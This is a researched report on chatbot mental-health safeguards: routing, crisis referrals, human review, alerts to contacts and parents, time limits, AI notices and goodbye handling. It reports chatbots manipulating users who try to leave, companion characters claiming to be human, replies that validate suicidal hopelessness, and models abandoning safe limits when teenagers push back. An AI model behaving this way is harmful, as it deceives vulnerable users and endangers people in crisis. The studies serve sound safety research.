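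OpenAI first responded with Turley's explanation. It kept the router on, gave users no way to opt out, and continued to identify the model only when asked. The October move to Instant made answers faster but still overrode the user's choice of model. In January 2026, when it announced GPT-4o's retirement date, the company also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and give adults more freedom (OpenAI, 2026).

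### What happened to routing in 2026

OpenAI had begun to remove its ordinary router before then. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose reasoning themselves. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* noted that Instant was also the fastest and cheapest model in the series.

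That announcement concerned reasoning and did not mention distress. But a safety switch would have made little difference for these users by then, because the router had been sending distressed users to the Instant model since October, and these users now started with that model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could mean several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the GPT-5.1 models were retired on 11 March. Developers could still use the retired models, so an outside app could offer GPT-4o without ChatGPT's router.

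In May, OpenAI described training ChatGPT itself to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, alongside the safety summaries. By October, the standard chat models were GPT-6 Luna on the free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI didn't mention the safety router when it announced the December, January and October changes, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT still uses one when users are in distress. The original reason for the router is mostly gone, because users can no longer pick the old model that OpenAI trusted least with these conversations.

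Other companies could route distressed users to a different model without announcing it, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. Anthropic publicly documents a system for switching models, but it covers different risks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, another Claude model can answer when a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 raises concerns about areas such as hacking or dangerous biology. The app shows a notice, labels the answer with the model's name, and stays on the replacement model until the user switches back.

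Users can turn this switching off, but the safety check still applies. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to another model. This would be bad for someone in distress, who might take the pause as abandonment. The notice and the label would be easier to adopt, but they would need careful wording, since telling people they have been flagged as at risk could embarrass them or put them off.

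### One safer model instead of a router

The alternative is to train the default model to handle every conversation well. If the safer model is expensive to run, routing only some messages to it saves money. The illustrative classifier described earlier would flag about 0.55% of messages. If a reasoning model cost ten times as much per answer as a fast one, routing those messages would raise the total cost by about 5%, while using the reasoning model for everything would multiply it by ten. A broader trigger would save less. If the router switched 10% of messages because they were emotional, the total cost would rise by 90%, and many more users would wait for a slow reply.

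A router is also quicker to change. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Fortune (2025) that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one piece at a time. OpenAI could improve the answers GPT-4o users got in a crisis without retraining GPT-4o or taking it away again. Fortune also reported that OpenAI hoped to eventually combine its models into one.

The main weakness of routing is that a missed signal leaves the user with the weaker model. Suppose the ordinary model answers 20% of dangerous messages badly, the safer model answers 8% badly, and the router catches 80% of these messages. The overall failure rate is 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 8%, or 10.4%. A single default model that failed 10% of the time would do better than this system, even though it is worse than the safer model. The real gap could be wider, because veiled hints that the router misses may also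 be hard for the ordinary model to interpret. So a company that routes conversations still needs a default model that can recognise danger, as Ash's did in most of the cases its classifier missed.

However, a single model has no second system to correct its mistakes, and current models still make them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, tested 18 chatbot models in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, models without instructions about teenage users failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this pattern. A distress router might not help much here, since a teenager arguing about medication may not seem distressed.

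Retraining the default model can also affect people who never discuss anything sensitive. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, accuracy on a test of about 4,000 factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI's addendum doesn't explain the change. It may have nothing to do with the mental health training, and differences this small could partly be due to chance. Still, a company that relies on one model has to check for such side effects across all its uses, whereas a router limits them to the messages it sends to another model.

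A single model keeps the same voice when a conversation turns serious, until the company replaces it and everyone's chatbot changes at once. In Wu's data, posts under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, well above their level when users discovered the router.

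## Crisis lines, human reviewers and alerts to relatives

Switching to a better model still leaves the user alone with a chatbot, but a service can also try to involve another person. The options differ mainly in how much privacy the user gives up. Displaying a hotline number or a crisis button reveals nothing to anyone else. Human review lets a stranger read the conversation, an alert lets a friend or parent know that something is wrong, and a report to emergency services can lead to police arriving at the user's home.

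### Hotline numbers and crisis buttons

The mildest response is a crisis referral that the model writes into its reply. Current models do this very reliably the first time. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish never to wake up again to a stated intent to act. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they gave it in their first reply.

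The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user declined it. The script allowed up to ten refusals, and the researchers counted how many times each chatbot repeated the recommendation after a refusal. The average was 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost always dropped the referral after the first refusal. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

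Repeating a referral more often isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but after the user changed the subject it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Hardly any chatbot asked why the user was refusing. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what stood in the way, although courses that teach laypeople to respond to a suicidal person treat persuasion as a core skill. Chatbots that dropped the referral early were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

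When users stated an intent to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, the chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals of the referral, though they were far more likely to return to it later. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a developer interface with no added instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Real users also explain, soften or reverse their refusals, but the scripted users did not.

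A banner or button avoids part of this problem because the app can keep it on the screen even if the user repeatedly refuses. ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" message with details of the 988 line, and Claude and Ash have their own banners. A one-tap call button also saves a distressed person from having to copy a number, but it doesn't help someone who already knows the number and doesn't want to call.

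### Why people don't call

Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis-line details while searching online about suicide call the line. Many patients who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help.

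These findings come from search engines and hospitals, and chatbot users might respond differently. Companies could easily count taps on a crisis button, and publishing that count would be more informative than another test of whether the model offers a referral. But a tap doesn't show that the user stayed on the line or that the call helped.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, found that respondents were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services available. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling. Sixteen percent of respondents went to sleep after the conversation, which the researchers treat as a sign that the danger had eased. It may be, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the chatbot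 contributed.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health concerns, helps explain the reluctance. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was that they didn't want to burden other people. A hotline number gives such a person little new information, and calling it would mean turning to another person, which they are trying to avoid.

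The same survey found that the preference for crisis escalation fell as participants' conditions became more serious, so the people who most need outside help may want it least. Escalation may still be right, because the survey measured preferences rather than outcomes, and someone in crisis can reject help and later be glad of it. But a safeguard that depends on the user's cooperation is less likely to work for these people.

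### Companion apps and general assistants in a crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Character.AI and Replika, the best-known companion apps, through their public interfaces. Nepal and colleagues didn't test either app. Most of the 2026 team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

The researchers simulated six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, at two stages of crisis: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. At each stage, each simulated person had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for a total of 960. Three of the chatbots were Character.AI characters. A separate model, GPT-5.4, then labelled the replies for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, such as validating hopeless beliefs or discouraging human contact.

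| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap in crisis referrals was even wider. When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps gave a referral in 5.4% of the 20-turn conversations and the general assistants in 82.9%. When the user described a suicide plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

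At the earlier stage, the companion apps offered about 60% as much nonjudgmental listening as the general assistants, so a user could easily feel cared for and never see a crisis line. Recognising the danger was not enough to prevent harm. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still produced repeated harmful behaviour in 82.5%.

The harm rates are less certain than the referral rates. Labelling a reply as "minimising" takes judgment, and the labelling model, GPT-5.4, comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not check as part of that approval whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Referrals are easier to spot, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 5% and 83%. However, the study scored the chatbots' replies, so it may have missed banners that an app displayed separately. The simulated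 users were also Singaporean, so the low rates don't establish that the apps broke California's referral rule.

### What human reviewers do

A person then reads the flagged conversation. OpenAI's reviewers also consider the user's behaviour over time. In cases of possible violence, they can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI said in April 2026 that users can appeal a ban, an option its 2025 description had not mentioned.

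Al-Sibai also quotes a privacy objection to human review from Stephen Hardwick, a public defender. He worried that lawyers could lose confidentiality if chatbots reported their queries, since criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. She notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

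However, removing the reviewers would make alerts to relatives more intrusive, because many families would hear about crises that didn't exist. A confidential reviewer whom the user will never meet is usually less intrusive than a mistaken message to their mother. This defence doesn't justify reading the chats of people who have nobody to alert, unless the reviewers can help them in some other way.

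### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI built its alert for adults around consent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May, and its current rules are in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. It works as follows:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. Nothing is active until they do.
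3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and at launch OpenAI said it would also suggest ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small trained team reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. It gives the user's name, explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.
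6. The contact decides what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking directly about suicide, since research shows that the question doesn't increase suicidal thoughts, and calling emergency services if the danger is immediate.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. At launch the trigger was talk of self-harm, but OpenAI now describes it as talk of suicide, which is narrower.

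The warning in the third step is an unusually strong privacy protection, because OpenAI promises that if the user doesn't get it, no reviewer will read the conversation and the contact won't be alerted. The warning also gives the user a chance to call the contact first. But it gives someone who doesn't want help time to leave the conversation or delete the contact, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether deleting the contact then stops the alert.

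The one-hour target covers only the review, so a message sent at three in the morning may still go unread until later that morning. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

The larger problem is that people have to know about Trusted Contact in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account heard nothing about it either. When they asked ChatGPT, it first suggested they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. A suggestion at that point comes late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation.

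OpenAI reports "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers. Adoption matters because the feature reaches someone only if every step succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users in danger have an active contact, the monitoring catches 80% of their crises, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and half of the contacts respond in time. A contact would then respond in time for 1.8% of the users in danger (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50). Perfect detection and review would raise this to only 2.5%, while getting a quarter of these users to name a contact would raise it to 9%. Offering the feature at sign-up could therefore matter more than improving the classifier.

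Suicide prevention experts consulted by NPR were cautiously positive. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, said that people who had lived through suicidal crises had asked for something similar in her focus groups. They wanted to choose a person in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues' survey is consistent with her doubt. Lockman wants to see research on the feature's effects before she believes it saves lives.

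### Alerts to parents

Teenagers can't use Trusted Contact. Instead, OpenAI alerts a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI launched these alerts in September 2025 for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). In July 2026, it added alerts for accounts it bans over violent activity. It said fiction, gaming, discussion of the news and general anger should not trigger these. It later added alerts about disordered eating.

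OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules, which differ from those for adults in several ways:

| | Trusted Contact | Alert to a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | One adult of the user's choice | The one parent or guardian with a linked account |
| Triggers | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or a ban over violence |
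| Human review first | Always | For self-harm and eating; the process for bans may differ |
| Warning to the user before review | Yes | OpenAI mentions none |
| What the recipient learns | That suicide came up | The type of concern, and any ban |
| How the user can stop it | Remove the contact | Unlink the account, which notifies the parent |

Neither kind of alert includes a transcript, but teenagers have less control because alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Teenagers are less independent than adults, which can justify some of this difference, but the difference also means that OpenAI's assurances to adults don't apply to teenagers.

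Outsiders can't easily judge whether the alerts work. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky note that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, or how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. They warn that slow or unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. A parent who relies on the system may take a lack of alerts as good news and ask fewer questions than a parent without the system.

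### When the parent is the danger

An alert also works only if its recipient helps. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from a young person in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each message. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, just before OpenAI launched its parent alerts, so the participants judged the replies and the role of chatbots rather than the alerts.

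Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to lead young people to human help. One said that a chatbot "should be a bridge to humans". They disliked flat refusals, which could convince a lonely teenager there was no point in asking anyone. But they also thought that a correct referral could scare a young person off. One said that a 14-year-old with a 33-year-old partner would not call a sexual assault hotline because she would not think of the relationship as violent. The same practitioner thought that accurately stating that school staff must report abuse would terrify most children.

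The practitioners were especially wary of advice to talk to a parent. In a case about a child without enough food, one participant said the cause might be the parent's addiction. Another said that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities. They sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told one child to go to their mother, one participant thought this could be very dangerous, while another approved. Either could be right, because they had only a single message to judge from.

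In discussing alerts, Cha and colleagues conclude that the guardian who monitors a young person may be the one harming them. A chatbot can ask a child which adults are safe before it suggests one, but OpenAI's alert can go only to the linked parent, who is also notified if the account is unlinked. Leaving out the transcript may not protect the child enough, because an abusive parent could punish them just for having confided in someone.

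Human review could prevent some of these alerts if reviewers look for signs of abuse and have permission to withhold the message. OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. It might be better to let teenagers name a second adult in advance, which would give them some of the choice that makes Trusted Contact safer for adults. That adult could be a school counsellor, whom one practitioner wanted at the top of any list of people to turn to.

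### False alarms and lost trust

When OpenAI launched the parent alerts, it accepted that some would be false alarms, arguing that it was better to alert a parent so they could step in "than to stay silent". This is reasonable for a family that would respond to a mistake with an awkward talk, but much less reasonable for one where a mistake would lead to a beating, and the company applies the same policy to both. Reviewers reduce mistakes but can't eliminate them, since they see only what the user typed.

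Alerts may also make users less candid. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may contact her parents can stop mentioning self-harm, use a logged-out session or move to another app. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research finding that worries about confidentiality may keep adolescents from consulting doctors. There is no obvious reason why chatbots would be different.

This objection has a fairly good answer for adults, who choose the feature and the recipient and get a warning before anyone reads the chat. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey ranked honesty above warmth in a chatbot, which suggests that a plain warning may reduce trust less than a hidden process would. The answer is weaker for teenagers. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing how often teenagers mention distress before and after linking their accounts, though a drop could mean that they felt better or that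 they had stopped talking about their distress.

### Contacting emergency services

The most intrusive response is for the company to call for help itself. OpenAI notifies the police about imminent and credible threats to other people, but its policy in August 2025 was not to notify them about self-harm.

OpenAI considered an exception for minors. In September 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Altman told The Guardian that calling the authorities in such a case "may be very reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The article also said that the company had released no written policy. OpenAI's later descriptions leave contacting emergency services to others. In April 2026 it said that ChatGPT directs users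 to emergency help in the most serious cases, and its current guidance tells parents and trusted contacts to call emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

This leaves a large gap for adults who haven't named a contact. They may get nothing stronger than advice, even if the monitoring system indicates that they are almost certainly about to die. The lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death makes a similar complaint about a 15-year-old. In defense of OpenAI's caution, a rescue call needs a location, which a chat may not reveal, and an unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis. Those risks justify a very high threshold for calling and a preference for medical responders, but they are a weaker argument for never calling.

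After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. The company said that under the new criteria it would have told the police about an account that it banned in June 2025 but did not report. Looser criteria will catch more real threats, but they will also send the police to more people who were only venting. OpenAI has announced no similar change for self-harm, where a mistaken police visit would hurt the person the safeguard is meant to protect.

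## Break reminders and time limits

Alerts and crisis referrals depend on detecting danger in what the user writes. A timer only has to measure how long someone has been chatting, so it works even for users who hide their distress and doesn't require anyone to process their messages. But a teenager revising for an exam gets the same interruption as one who can't stop talking to a chatbot boyfriend.

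Users can dismiss a break reminder, but a time limit blocks further chat. Some services also repeat a notice that the chatbot is not human, to weaken attachment rather than end the session.

### What starts and resets the clock

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced ChatGPT's break reminders on 4 August 2025. During a long session, a box appears with the words "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The buttons in OpenAI's illustration read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither closes the conversation. OpenAI didn't define a long session or say what would reset the count, and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises teenagers break reminders and cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, but gives no interval for either.

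In late 2024, Character.AI announced a notice that appears after an hour on the platform and, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, asks whether the user wants to keep going. Users could dismiss it with a click, though Axios reported that the company planned to eventually remove that option for teenagers.

In autumn 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day. The company said it would lower the limit in stages before ending such chat for them on 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. It is unclear whether time with the app open but idle counted towards the limit.

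Microsoft had earlier limited chats by number of messages instead of minutes. Its Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, produced replies that were hostile or professed love in long conversations, so Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one answer. Microsoft began raising the caps within days.

| Safeguard | What starts the clock | What resets it | What the user sees |
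|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | A session of undisclosed length | Undisclosed | A box with two buttons |
| Character.AI hourly notice | The start of a session | A new session, after a pause of undisclosed length | A question about whether to continue |
| Character.AI limit for minors, autumn 2025 | The day's first chat | A new day | No more open-ended chat that day |
| Bing session cap, February 2023 | The first message on a topic | Starting a new topic | A prompt to start a new topic |
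| Bing daily cap, February 2023 | The day's first message | A new day | No more chat that day |

Bing's session cap also cleared the conversation, so the model started afresh. Break reminders and daily limits don't necessarily do this. If a user takes a break and then reopens the same chat, the long history is still there, and OpenAI says long histories can weaken a model's safety training. The break may help the user without making the next reply safer.

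### Four sessions in one day

Suppose a child chats with one service in four 55-minute sessions, for a total of three hours and 40 minutes. The rules in this table use the intervals in California's two companion-chatbot laws:

| Rule | If each pause resets the clock | If the service adds up the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder after three hours | Never appears | Appears 15 minutes into the fourth session |
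| One-hour session limit | Never acts | Stops the second session after five minutes |
| Two-hour daily limit | Stops the third session after ten minutes | Stops the third session after ten minutes |

The daily limit gives the same result in both columns because pauses don't reset it. The other two rules depend on how long a pause must last to end a session. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, then repeated the analysis with thresholds of 60 and 90 minutes. If the child in the example takes 45-minute pauses, the 30-minute threshold gives four sessions and the 60-minute threshold gives one long session.

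The choice of session definition hardly affected the experiment's averages. Giving the chatbot a more relational personality increased total session time by 11.4% under the 60-minute definition and 10.7% under the 90-minute one. For the child, however, it determines whether a session limit ever takes effect. The experiment also points to the risk that a company could add a break reminder while giving its chatbot a personality that makes it harder to leave.

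None of these rules counts time the child spends on another company's chatbot, where the count starts from zero. After reaching the two-hour limit, she would still have 100 of her planned 220 minutes left, and she could use them all on a second service without reaching its own two-hour limit. A second account could have the same effect. A limit set on the phone can cover several apps, but not the family laptop. Quiet hours solve a different problem by letting a parent block chatting at set times, such as two in the morning.

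### Evidence from gambling and phones

No published trial seems to have tested whether a break reminder makes chatbot users stop, let alone whether it leaves them better off. The closest evidence comes from gambling sites and phone apps.

Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, using 1.6 million real online slot-machine sessions. A simple message led 0.67% of the gamblers who saw it to stop. A version that also compared them with other players and addressed common false beliefs about gambling led 1.39% to stop, about twice the share, though more than 98% still kept playing.

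ChatGPT's reminder resembles the simple version. If it worked equally well, 1,000 reminders would end about seven sessions. The true figure could easily be higher, since chatting offers no jackpot and some users may finish a thought and leave ten minutes later. But anyone who sees a reminder after hours of chat has, like the gamblers, already passed up many chances to stop.

Phone apps have produced larger effects, mostly among people who wanted help. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied one sec, an app that makes users wait briefly when they open a distracting app and then asks whether they want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open those apps, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. In a separate experiment, the option to cancel helped most, and a message encouraging reflection didn't help. This suggests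 that ChatGPT's box may not work well, because it encourages reflection and has no button for leaving. But one sec acts before a session starts, when there is no conversation to interrupt.

Time limits also have some experimental support. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave a random group of adult American smartphone users a tool for setting their own daily limits, and their use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16%. A teenager has more reason to evade a company's limit than these adults had to evade their own, but a compulsory limit also affects people who would never set one.

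Making a chatbot awkward to use could backfire by increasing the time people spend with it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to complete short writing tasks with six deliberately inconvenient chatbots. One hid each reply after 15 seconds, and another answered only with questions. The tasks took longer with all six, although the study was about keeping writers involved in their work rather than about dependence. Chen and Gero also considered making users wait a long time for each reply, but rejected the idea because it risked feeling punitive in a quick exchange.

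The evidence suggests that a dismissible reminder will change only a few people's behavior. That can be enough to justify something so cheap and harmless, but a company shouldn't count it as serious protection for someone who can't stop. A limit is likely to reduce use of the service that imposes it, but these experiments don't show whether chatbot users would then get more sleep or just open another app.

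### Long use and harmful use

Limiting someone's time with a chatbot helps only if the amount of time is part of the problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues against defining overreliance by intensity alone, because someone would then have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. It instead uses patterns in conversations that suggest the use has become compulsive, shut out other people or reduced the user's autonomy.

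One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, the study of people who used chatbots in a crisis, regularly turned to a chatbot for the motivation to get out of bed and called this "embarrassing". The study presents the case as possible overreliance. A conversation like that may last only five minutes, which is too short to trigger a session timer. A timer could, however, interrupt someone who spends four hours writing a fantasy story with a chatbot and may be fine.

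Time spent with a chatbot still helps identify people who are likely to keep using it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users and had 439 responses to its second survey, including 108 from people who had quit. Those who had used the chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it later (odds ratio 1.95). Using it for companionship or disclosing more about themselves didn't significantly predict whether they would continue. The result doesn't establish that continued use harms people.

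A service could therefore check for other signs, such as lost sleep or repeated failed attempts to leave, when a session runs long. This would be better targeted than a timer alone, but less private, because the service would have to analyse the conversation.

### Notices that the chatbot is not human

Laws in California and New York require some chatbots to remind users that they are not human. The theory is that people will become less attached if they remember that their chat partner can't feel anything. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed this theory in a February 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

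UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the case against these reminders. People in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a chatbot, and become attached anyway. Knowing may even strengthen the attachment, because people confide more easily in something that won't judge them or repeat what they say to others, and confiding makes them feel closer. For an isolated person, the reminder repeats that their one source of support isn't a person.

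The researchers worry most that a notice could encourage a suicidal user to think of death as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide said in a final message that they wanted to join a chatbot.

A recent experiment supports the claim that most adults learn nothing new from the notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Even without the label, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. Opinions moved by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 points among those who didn't. The label also didn't meaningfully change how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot.

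But these were adults having one short conversation about politics, so the result is weak evidence about a 13-year-old who has spent months in a romance with a character, or about someone with delusions. The case for notices is strongest for such users, especially when the chatbot misleads them. Common Sense Media found that Character.AI's companions may claim to be real despite the app's disclaimers.

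Some indirect evidence also links seeing a chatbot as human-like to its influence on users' social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. However, chatbot users who saw it as more human-like reported that it affected their dealings with other people more. A notice might reduce that influence if it changed how people saw the chatbot, but the trial didn't test notices, and the influence can be good or bad.

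The claim that notices harm lonely users is plausible but also untested, and the researchers treat it as a reason for more study. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best. Laestadius also wants to identify when a service should pause the notices. Pausing them during a conversation with a lonely or suicidal user would again require a classifier.

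The chatbot's behaviour might be a better trigger. If a character claims to be a real person, the app could correct it immediately, which would help a confused user without interrupting someone who already understands. The wording could change too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw both the label and the instructions telling the chatbot to persuade them. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot about five points colder than the group that saw only the label. A companion app could similarly say "This character is designed to keep you chatting", if that were true of the app. Nobody knows whether that would reduce dependence, but it would tell users something they may not already know.

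### What happens when users say goodbye

A user who follows a break reminder's advice may say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to object. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The people most likely to see a break reminder are therefore especially likely to say goodbye.

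The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. Emotional appeals followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, made no such appeals, so companion chatbots can be built without them.

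To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
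| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious. The other appeals made some people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases, and in a sample of the continued chats, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied only to be polite. One person responded to repeated pleas by reassuring the chatbot and telling it to take care of itself.

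Even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than an extra minute and a half on average. The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and someone who has talked to the same character for a year might respond quite differently. In another of the team's experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them.

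Break reminders could easily avoid this problem by including a button that closes the chat without sending the model a farewell, so the chatbot would not generate a plea to stay. ChatGPT's original reminder lacked such a button.

### Why teenagers find it hard to leave

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied attachments that had lasted much longer than 15 minutes. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was right for about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The researchers found the posts by searching for terms related to attachment and overuse, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

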